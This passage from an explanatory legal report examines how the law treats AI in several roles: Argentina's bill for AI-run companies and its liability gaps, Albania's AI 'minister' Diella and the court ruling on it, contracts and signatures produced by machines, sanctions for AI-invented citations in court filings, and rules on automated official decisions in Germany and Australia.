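Whether a human must oversee the AI depends on the bill's final wording. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but she also said that the management body should include at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so if that is enough, one AI-run company could supervise another. If the final text instead requires a human who is competent to control the system, it will require more than Delaware law, under which directors must be human but need not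 understand the company's software.

Criticism continued after the concession. In late September Oscar Soria, co-founder of a think tank called The Common Initiative, told the news agency EFE that giving legal personality to an autonomous AI was irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps the last idea humanity would have. Technology analysts called the bill a leap into the void, according to *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026). A month after Bullrich's announcement, these reports still described the bill as giving AI legal personality, so the government may not yet have published its new wording.

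At the end of September the bill was still in committee, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since, so the 1972 law remains in force. The lower house has a separate, more cautious bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, but it would modernise the 1972 law instead of replacing it, and it promises human responsibility and safeguards for third parties.

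### Investment, safety and who pays

The government's main argument is economic freedom. Paula Taddei Farfán, an official who appeared with Sturzenegger, told senators that the reform would make investment easier and cut regulatory costs. She said the state would stop presuming it knows better than private individuals how to organise their businesses.

Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, told the committee that founders leave Argentina because the laws of Delaware or Silicon Valley are closer to how business is done. This is a good reason to make it quicker to form a company or issue shares, but a weaker reason to allow AI directors, because Delaware and California both require human directors.

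Sturzenegger said there was no reason to think that companies without humans would be less safe. He may be right about many everyday decisions, and he will be right about more as AI improves. But a company that makes fewer mistakes than its rivals still makes some, and the people it harms need someone to compensate them.

Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, told senators that the 1972 law needs changing, but that this bill's only use is to limit businesspeople's liability so that they answer for nothing. His complaint applies to limited liability in general, which also protects the owners of companies run by humans, but it is stronger against AI-run companies because penalties cannot deter software.

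Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic, wrote the academic paper on which the government based the AI provisions and spoke at the August hearing. The dispute has spread beyond Argentina. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against the plan in June and publicly argued with Milei about it, as Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) reports. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also responded to it.

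Neuroscientist Erik Hoel and physicist Anthony Aguirre call for natural persons to control every legal entity in their November 2026 essay *The Rights Monster*. This rule would be broader than a ban on AI directors because it would also cover companies that have no board. But courts would have to decide what counts as control, and a founder who could overrule the AI at any time but never does might pass the test.

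### Zucca's analysis of split companies and shared defects

Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, asks who pays when an AI entity causes harm. His paper, whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. His first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many companies that each have very little money.

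Suppose an owner has 100 delivery robots in one company with $10 million in assets. If a robot causes a $2 million accident, the company can pay in full. If the owner instead puts each robot in its own company with $100,000, the victim gets at most $100,000, or 5 percent of the loss. A law requiring every company to hold $100,000 would not help, because each one already does. Zucca finds that the owner would keep most of the protection from liability even with a small group of robots in each company.

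Argentina's bill would make this kind of splitting easier. Marval reports that founders could form a company by private document with electronic signatures, and that every type of company could have a single member.

Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same model, so insurance, the usual solution, could fail to cover their losses. If each robot has a 1 percent chance of a $2 million accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the 100 companies can expect about one accident a year and could cover an average year by paying $20,000 each into a shared fund. But if a defect in the model makes all 100 robots fail together, the fund will have only $2 million to pay $200 million in claims.

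The model's developer is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors, keeping little of the risk. The victims are worse off than the investors because they cannot price the risk they take on. Some financial rules make such lenders keep at least 5 percent of the risk, but Zucca concludes that an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm from its defects.

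Requiring more capital may not solve the problem either. Some insurance rules require enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability, or all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 300 years could fall outside that requirement, so preventing it might not reduce the capital a company must hold. Zucca warns that such rules can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

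Zucca does not reject limited liability for AI entities, but he would add up liability across all companies under common control. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. As Bullrich has described it, her amendment does neither. A responsible person could help find out what went wrong, but few people could pay $200 million. Ohio's bill is closer to Zucca's first remedy because it lets victims claim against a parent company that deliberately underfunds its AI subsidiary.

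### Operating in countries that bar AI directors

If Argentina passes the original version of its bill, an AI-run company formed there could probably do business in many places that do not allow AI directors. Delaware's rule that directors must be human applies only to companies formed in Delaware, and American courts would normally apply Argentine law to an Argentine company's internal affairs. An Argentine company that opened an office in an American state would normally have to register there and appoint a local agent to receive legal papers, but it would not have to replace its management.

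The state laws that deny AI personhood would not stop an AI from acting through an Argentine company either. The AI could even use the company to fill positions it cannot hold directly, such as manager of an LLC in many American states or second director of a British company.

Germany has traditionally applied the law of the place where a company is actually managed, at least to companies from outside the European Union that no treaty protects. An Argentine company managed from Berlin could therefore lose its limited liability in Germany, leaving its owners to pay its debts. It is unclear where an AI manages a company from, since the software may run in several countries at once. A court would probably look for the people who set the AI's goals.

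Other features of the bill could also attract foreign founders. Marval reports that a company's bylaws could send internal disputes to arbitration and apply foreign law to them. Argentine registries could not add their own conditions, so a registrar who doubted that anyone was supervising an AI could not demand more than the law requires. But the government's retreat in August suggests that domestic opposition can limit the competition for registrations that LoPucki predicted.

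Banks may be a bigger obstacle than company law. Most countries require banks to identify the people who own or control a corporate customer before opening an account, so a company that could not name a human would struggle to open one and get paid, wherever it was registered. Regulators also usually vet each senior manager of a bank or insurer.

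## Albania's AI minister

Governments, like companies, have rules on who can hold their top posts. Albania seemed to break one on 11 September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a fourth-term cabinet that included an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian). According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement, the state's purchases of goods, services and construction.

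Diella had already been an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, since January 2025, helping people obtain official documents. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella's avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

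Procurement is one of the most corrupt parts of the Albanian state, and the European Commission has repeatedly called this corruption a major obstacle to membership in the European Union. Rama promised that with Diella in charge, tenders (competitions for public contracts) would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

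### The title and the decrees

Rama gave Diella the title of minister, but he holds the legal responsibility himself. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama prime minister. In AI World's translation, Article 2 also makes him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella as a virtual minister. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the rest of the cabinet. The Albanian Government's list of members names 16 ministers besides Rama and mentions Diella only in Rama's entry.

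The president's office seems to have recognized the legal problem. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. His office said that Article 2 gave a function to the prime minister, and that Rama was the one who met the constitution's requirements (Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*).

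Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister, and only adult citizens are eligible. Ministers also deliberate and vote in the Council of Ministers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) concludes that ministers must be natural persons, although the constitution does not mention AI.

On 18 September Rama used some of his speaking time in parliament to play a video of Diella. He justified this by pointing out that the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

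In the video, Diella's voice told members that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). TheNigeriaLawyer (2025) reported that it was unclear who had written the speech. The speech's argument resembles Thaler's claim that the "deviser" of an invention need not be a person. Both are weak because a law can exclude machines without mentioning them, as a rule that ministers must be eligible for parliament does.

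### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Sali Berisha, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, promised a constitutional challenge the same month (Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). Thirty-nine members of parliament then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute.

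The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Its decision, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces, considers three kinds of case that the court can hear and finds that this one fits none of them:

- The court can review general rules, but the passages about Diella have legal effects only for the prime minister.
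- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute.
- It can decide whether an official was eligible for a post, but Diella is not a constitutional official, whatever the decrees call it.

The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program with no legal capacity or rights, so the rules on who can be a minister do not apply to it. The court also said Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the passages down as unconstitutional.

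Oddly, the rule that ministers must be people did not apply to Diella because it is not a person. The opposition lost, but the court confirmed that Albania has no AI minister in law. The government can keep using the title because the court treated it as having no legal effect. Nobody has to approve the title a prime minister gives a chatbot, whereas patent offices could refuse a form that named DABUS as the inventor.

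The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. This principle could matter more in future than the ruling on the decrees. If a ministry claimed that Diella itself had awarded a contract, a losing bidder could cite the principle to challenge the award. The principle would be less useful against an official who signed whatever Diella recommended, because that official would formally have used their own power.

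### Diella's work in procurement

Rama presented Diella as the minister for all procurement, but later said that it only processes data and provides quick answers. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him as saying, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, he called it an AI "instrument" (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

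There is no public evidence that Diella has ever evaluated a tender. A month after the announcement, DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, its code or how humans supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In February 2026 he said there was still no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

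The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. But by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, so officials may already use it. The court's decision did not depend on how they use it.

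It is also unclear how Diella's output would affect the award of a contract. The decrees do not take the power to award contracts away from public purchasing bodies, so their officials presumably still sign them. The government does not appear to have said whether those officials could ignore a recommendation from Diella or would have to give reasons for doing so.

### The lawsuit over Diella's face and voice

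Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed their use for one year in the e-Albania assistant. She says nobody told her the assistant would become a minister, and she found out while watching Rama present his cabinet.

Bisha is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a company that helped produce the avatar for €1 million in damages. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she also asked the court to block Diella from serving as a minister until its final decision. The government called the lawsuit "meaningless".

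The court was due to consider the temporary block on 23 February 2026. It is unclear what the court decided, and an August IntelliNews article describing the dispute mentioned no ruling.

The case is mainly about personal data. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that using someone's image or voice beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. If Bisha describes the contract correctly, it expired in December 2025, so even the original assistant may then have needed a new agreement. Her lawsuit could remove Diella from the screen, which the constitutional challenge failed to do. But the government could then give the same software another face and keep calling it a minister.

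### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Anti-corruption prosecutors accuse them of helping a criminal group rig the agency's own tenders. The investigation covers 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Police arrested the last fugitive in the case, a businessman, on 26 August 2026. By mid-August the accused had been charged but not indicted, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

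The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The case still matters for Rama's plan because AKSHI manages the system that was supposed to prevent corruption in procurement. A program cannot take a bribe, but someone could bribe the people who run it to change its instructions or the data it receives.

The alleged methods also show how little an AI could do by evaluating bids. Prosecutors say the group inflated the value of contracts, chose winners in advance, and used threats to make competitors withdraw their complaints. A good model might detect an inflated price by comparing it with similar contracts. It would have more trouble detecting a tender written to suit one company, because that company's bid really would be the best match. It would have no information about threats unless someone reported them.

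### What the eligibility rule prevented

In Albania, the AI has the title, but humans keep the legal power and, as far as anyone can tell, do the work. This is the reverse of nominal compliance. Kazakhstan's SKAI, by contrast, casts a vote.

The rule on who can be a minister probably explains why the decrees gave the responsibility to Rama, and it means that Diella has no vote in the Council of Ministers. But Rama has said he never gave Diella responsibility for governing, so the rule may have prevented only something he didn't want to do.

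An AI with an empty title can still do harm if it confuses people about who is responsible. "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella," one Facebook user wrote when Rama announced the appointment. Under the decree, Rama is legally responsible for the system's "functioning", but this wording leaves unclear whether he would be accountable for one bad contract among thousands or only for a general failure of the software. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that Diella had also distracted the opposition, which ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

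Rama had used a similar arrangement before, with a human. According to an opinion piece in VoxNews, he put his own name forward for foreign minister in January 2019 because the president at the time refused to appoint his candidate, Gent Cakaj. Cakaj then ran the ministry as his deputy. The decree on Diella would allow much the same thing. If a later version of Diella became good enough to evaluate every tender, it could do so without any change to the decree, while Rama remained responsible on paper. The arrangement would then comply only nominally with a rule that a human must hold the office.

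### Rules for the procurement work itself

A rule about AI in procurement would apply whether the government called Diella a minister or an assistant. It would first require testing. Suppose testers ran Diella on 1,000 past tenders, including 50 that investigators knew were rigged. If it flagged 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 honest ones, it would have caught most of the rigged tenders, but fewer than a third of its 135 warnings would be correct. Officials could reasonably use such a system to decide which tenders to investigate, but not to disqualify bidders. Given the investigation, someone other than AKSHI should run the test and repeat it whenever the model changes.

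The rule would also require the government to publish the criteria before companies bid. If Diella scored bids to repair a school, each company would need to know how price and experience were weighted, and losing bidders would need to see their scores. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for an insider to change them halfway through to favour a friend.

Losing bidders would need a right to appeal to a person who could re-examine the evidence and overturn the result. This right also matters in the general law on automated official decisions. It might not be enough in Albania, where prosecutors allege that companies dropped their complaints under threat. The appeals body could be allowed to continue a case after the complainant withdraws, so that threatening the complainant would not necessarily end it.

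Albania does not seem to have adopted such a rule for Diella, and EU membership might not bring one. DW reports that the EU's AI Act treats systems like Diella as high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and welfare benefits, does not mention public procurement. A limit based on how an AI is used can therefore also fail to cover Diella if legislators leave procurement off the list.

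## Signatures produced by machines

In law, a signature can bind the signer to a text, as a tenant's signature on a lease does even if the tenant never read it. It can also certify that the signer has checked something, as an engineer's signature on the plans for a bridge does. Machines have been able to produce legally binding signatures for decades, but a signature that certifies a check is still expected to come from a person.

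### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main American rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which appears in West Virginia's code as *Automated transaction*, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. An electronic agent is a program that acts for someone without a person reviewing each step. It can also form a contract with a human, as an online shop's software does with a customer.

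The drafters' commentary explains that the intention behind a contract made by a machine comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that some might later act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The rule can therefore cover today's AI agents without an amendment.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The text expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's actions count as those of the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The model law has no force until a country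 enacts it.

An optional article covers actions by an AI agent that its user did not expect. Suppose a café's AI agent orders 400 litres of milk instead of 40. If the dairy often gets orders of that size, the café has to pay. If the agent instead offers £400 a litre, the dairy should realise that the café did not expect this, so it cannot hold the café to the price.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

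The leading case on mistakes by trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where a company called B2C2 traded using a program that based its prices on other orders on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

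In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. As the number of orders fell, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

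Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. That argument normally requires that one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. The later period matters because a programmer might discover a fault and leave the program running to profit from it.

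The court had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority accepted this and upheld the contracts. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

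This reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so a court could ask him why. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that the case could have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. The programmer of an AI agent may work for a company that knows nothing about the trade. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

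Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a human trader would have thought on seeing the trades. That question was easy to answer, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. The majority objected that people who choose to trade by computer have given up the chance of a last look. Mance's test makes contracts less certain, but it would work for an AI whose decisions no programmer could have predicted. UNCITRAL's article on surprises is similar, since it depends on what the parties could have expected and does not mention programmers.

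### Signing in the machine's own name

All these rules bind the AI's user. No country appears to let an AI sign a contract in its own name, and there is little sign of a serious proposal from 2025 or 2026 to allow it. The closest is a May 2026 working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), which offers contract terms to businesses that use automated systems. Even Argentina's bill for AI-run companies keeps a human representative to sign documents.

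Old cases about human agents suggest why. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion from the US Justice Department, traces them to a 1614 ruling that an agent must sign in the name of the person they represent. Most later courts held that a document signed in the agent's own name was void, while some held the agent personally liable. An AI has no money, so if it were liable, the other side would have nobody worth suing. The AI can already make contracts on its user's behalf, so the user would also gain little, except perhaps a way out of bad deals.

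### The presidential autopen

The 2005 opinion was about the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to "sign" it. The office concluded from the old cases that the president may do this by telling a subordinate to use an autopen, but it stressed that the president may not delegate the decision to approve the bill.

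Presidents have rarely used the permission to sign bills by autopen. *Undetectable Gun Act Renewal Signed With Autopen* (Blackman, 2013) quotes a White House reporter's count that President Obama had signed four of more than 700 bills this way.

Signing by machine became controversial in March 2025, when President Trump declared that pardons from President Biden's last days in office were "void". The Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, contrasted his statement with the 2005 opinion. The use of a machine is a weak reason to annul a pardon, since the Constitution does not mention a signature for pardons. Whether Biden made the decisions matters more. He told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he had, but that for some large groups he had approved the criteria rather than each name.

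The 2005 opinion does not settle whether approving criteria counts as deciding each case. That question would arise if a president approved criteria for clemency and an AI chose the prisoners who met them. An autopen could sign the resulting warrants, but someone could reasonably ask whether the president had decided anything about a prisoner whose name he never saw.

### Lawyers' filings and company accounts

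A signature certifying that the signer checked something depends even more on what the signer did. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every document filed in a US federal civil case. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to. People without lawyers sign for themselves and certify the same things.

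Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison under a related section.

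Nobody expects a chief executive to recheck millions of transactions, so Section 302 also makes the executives responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud. They must evaluate whether these controls work. Neither Section 302 nor Rule 11 stops an AI from writing the first draft.

### Penalties for invented citations

The best-known failure of this duty is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. One lawyer used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that cited nonexistent cases, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned both and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", quoting Rule 11 (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

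Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses invented material that judges did not notice.

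A case from September 2026 went beyond citations. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, asked ChatGPT to summarise the trial. His brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's supreme court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the disciplinary board. Aarons said he had not understood how much AI could invent.

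A federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of the same case, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lawyers who use tools made for legal work can be fined too. Charlotin's database lists fines from April 2026 for errors it attributes to LexisNexis products and CoCounsel.

Some signatures were already formalities before AI. Out-of-state lawyers often need a local lawyer to join them in a case, and the local lawyer may do little more than sign. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules, but fined only the other two. The local lawyer had accepted responsibility for the errors, which may be why he wasn't fined, but the result gives other local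 lawyers little reason to insist on more time.

Even a warning does not always lead to a real check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were false. He deleted the quotation marks but kept his wrong description of what the cases had decided. The court fined the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, $2,500.

### Whether penalties make lawyers check

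The record does not show that fines work well. More than two years after *Mata*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions worldwide, about 90 percent of them from 2025. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn notes that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

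The numbers then began to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better AI models and tools. Fines may also have helped, but the count does not measure whether lawyers are checking more. A lawyer who files an AI's brief unread appears in the database only if the AI got something wrong and the court noticed. If the AI improved fast enough, the count would fall even if lawyers had stopped checking.

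More accurate AI also weakens the financial reason to check its citations. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and a lawyer needs ten hours to read them all. If the AI gets one citation in 20 wrong, the lawyer finds two errors per brief on average, or one every five hours. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, only about one brief in 25 contains an error, and the lawyer has to read for 250 hours on average to find one. If the fine for filing a brief with an error were $3,000, a lawyer who didn't check would pay an average of about $120 a brief, even if courts caught every error. That is far less than ten hours of a lawyer's time costs.

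Some penalties are much larger. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports one of $109,700 in Oregon, including costs, and a lawyer can also lose clients or a licence. But fines large enough to make ten hours of reading worthwhile would ruin people over very rare mistakes.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

A checker can be useful even if it is less accurate than the AI it checks. Suppose an AI is right 98 percent of the time about whether a court has overturned an earlier ruling, and a lawyer is right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 68 of 1,000 rulings, and the AI will be right on 49 of those. A lawyer who always overrules the AI would make the brief less accurate. But the disagreements include 19 of the AI's 20 errors, so a lawyer could correct nearly all of those errors by taking a second look at the 68 rulings.

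This works only if the lawyer reaches a view before seeing the AI's answer. Someone who reads a confident, well-written answer first tends to agree with it, so the lawyer's errors are no longer independent of the AI's. Lawyers who use AI to save time are unlikely to do their own research first.

Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that checks whether a cited case exists, but it cannot tell whether the case supports the argument. Hicks describes research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These errors are less likely than a fake case to lead to a fine, and a lawyer who knows the client is still the best check on them.

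New rules differ in how well they fit this division of work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state now requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers can meet much of that duty with software, however good the AI becomes. In January, Governance Intelligence's *California State Senate bill aims to limit lawyers' use of AI* (2026) reported that California's SB 574 would require lawyers to review AI-generated work personally. Critics said the bill restated existing duties and added no new way to enforce them. Personal review is also the duty most likely to become a formality, because a lawyer who keeps finding nothing wrong will read less carefully.

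Rule 11 has an advantage here because what counts as a reasonable inquiry can change with the tools. Courts could come to accept a documented procedure, such as an automatic check of every citation and a lawyer's close reading of the main arguments. By signing, the lawyer would then vouch for the procedure, much as an executive vouches for internal controls. Courts could keep that from becoming a formality too by asking randomly chosen lawyers to show how they checked a filing, even one with no errors.

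## Official decisions made by machines

An official who signs a decision must normally have made it, whereas a lawyer may sign a filing that someone else wrote. Legislatures give public powers to particular office-holders, who can use them only in person or through staff they have properly authorised. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), one judge gave the example of a dog catcher who issues a tax demand. The recipient can safely ignore the demand, even if the sum is correct.

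The officer must also think about the case. Many powers give officers discretion to choose between several lawful outcomes. Courts in many countries set aside decisions by officials who applied a fixed policy without looking at the circumstances, or who simply did what someone else told them. Officials often have to give reasons, so that the person affected can tell whether an appeal is worthwhile and a court can check the reasoning. A computer can produce a decision, and even written reasons for it, without any authorised person having considered the case.

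### Germany's ban on automated discretion

Germany limits which official decisions a machine may make. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "Beurteilungsspielraum". A Beurteilungsspielraum is room to judge how an open-ended legal concept applies to the facts, and courts review such judgments only lightly.

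A notice that a household owes the standard broadcasting fee can be fully automated because the law fixes the amount. A person has to decide whether a café may put tables on the pavement, since this means weighing the café's interests against those of pedestrians and neighbours. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report only a few practical examples of fully automated decisions under provisions that allow them, mainly broadcasting fees and vehicle registration.

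Section 35a works like a role-based ban, since better software does not make a discretionary decision eligible for automation. German tax law is more flexible and lets computers assess tax unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The tax office's software picks out unusual returns for officials to check, staff examine others at random, and taxpayers can use a section of the form to ask for a human. Some scholars prefer this wording because the range of automated cases can grow as the technology improves. Bavaria went further in 2022 with a law that drops the limits in section 35a and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and offer people advice and hearings with a human.

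Breaking section 35a does not always have consequences. Most scholars think that an automated decision without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but still takes effect unless someone challenges it, and a court may overlook the error if it made no difference to the result. An automated decision that required discretion has a more serious defect and could be void from the start.

The bigger gap is that section 35a covers only fully automated decisions. German law does little to restrict software that recommends an outcome to an official, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find such software in many areas of government. They share the Law Commission's worry that officials will defer to it out of habit. If the official in the café case clicks "approve" on every recommendation, the authority still formally complies with section 35a.

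### The letter nobody read in *Pintarich*

Some Australian statutes take the opposite approach and treat a computer's output as an official decision. Examples include section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 and similar provisions in the country's social security and migration laws. These statutes settle who is responsible, and a person can challenge the computer's refusal as if an officer had made it, but they do not ensure that anyone has thought about the case.

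*Pintarich* shows what can happen without such a provision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The officer who handled the request spoke to both men, then typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. The officer had not read the letter when it went out on 8 December.

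The tax office sent Pintarich a letter offering to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake, and cancelled only a very small part of the remaining interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already decided to cancel that interest and could not decide again.

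All three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich had read the letter in its natural sense, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision of this kind requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and then express it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, so no decision had been made despite the letter.

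Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking, and he reasoned that the office could not disown such a letter. He also wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because computers already make complex decisions without human thought. The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

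A requirement of human thought is meant to protect citizens from careless government, but here it spared the government the consequences of its own mistake. The majority acknowledged that the result might seem unfair and thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be, probably rightly, since agencies now automate far more of their correspondence. The same reasoning could also hurt someone whose application a computer wrongly refuses. If nobody made a decision, there may be nothing to appeal against, although a court could still order an officer to make one. A statute like the one on business names avoids both problems if it covers the program in question.

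### The SCHUFA ruling on scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to companies as well as public authorities, and allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

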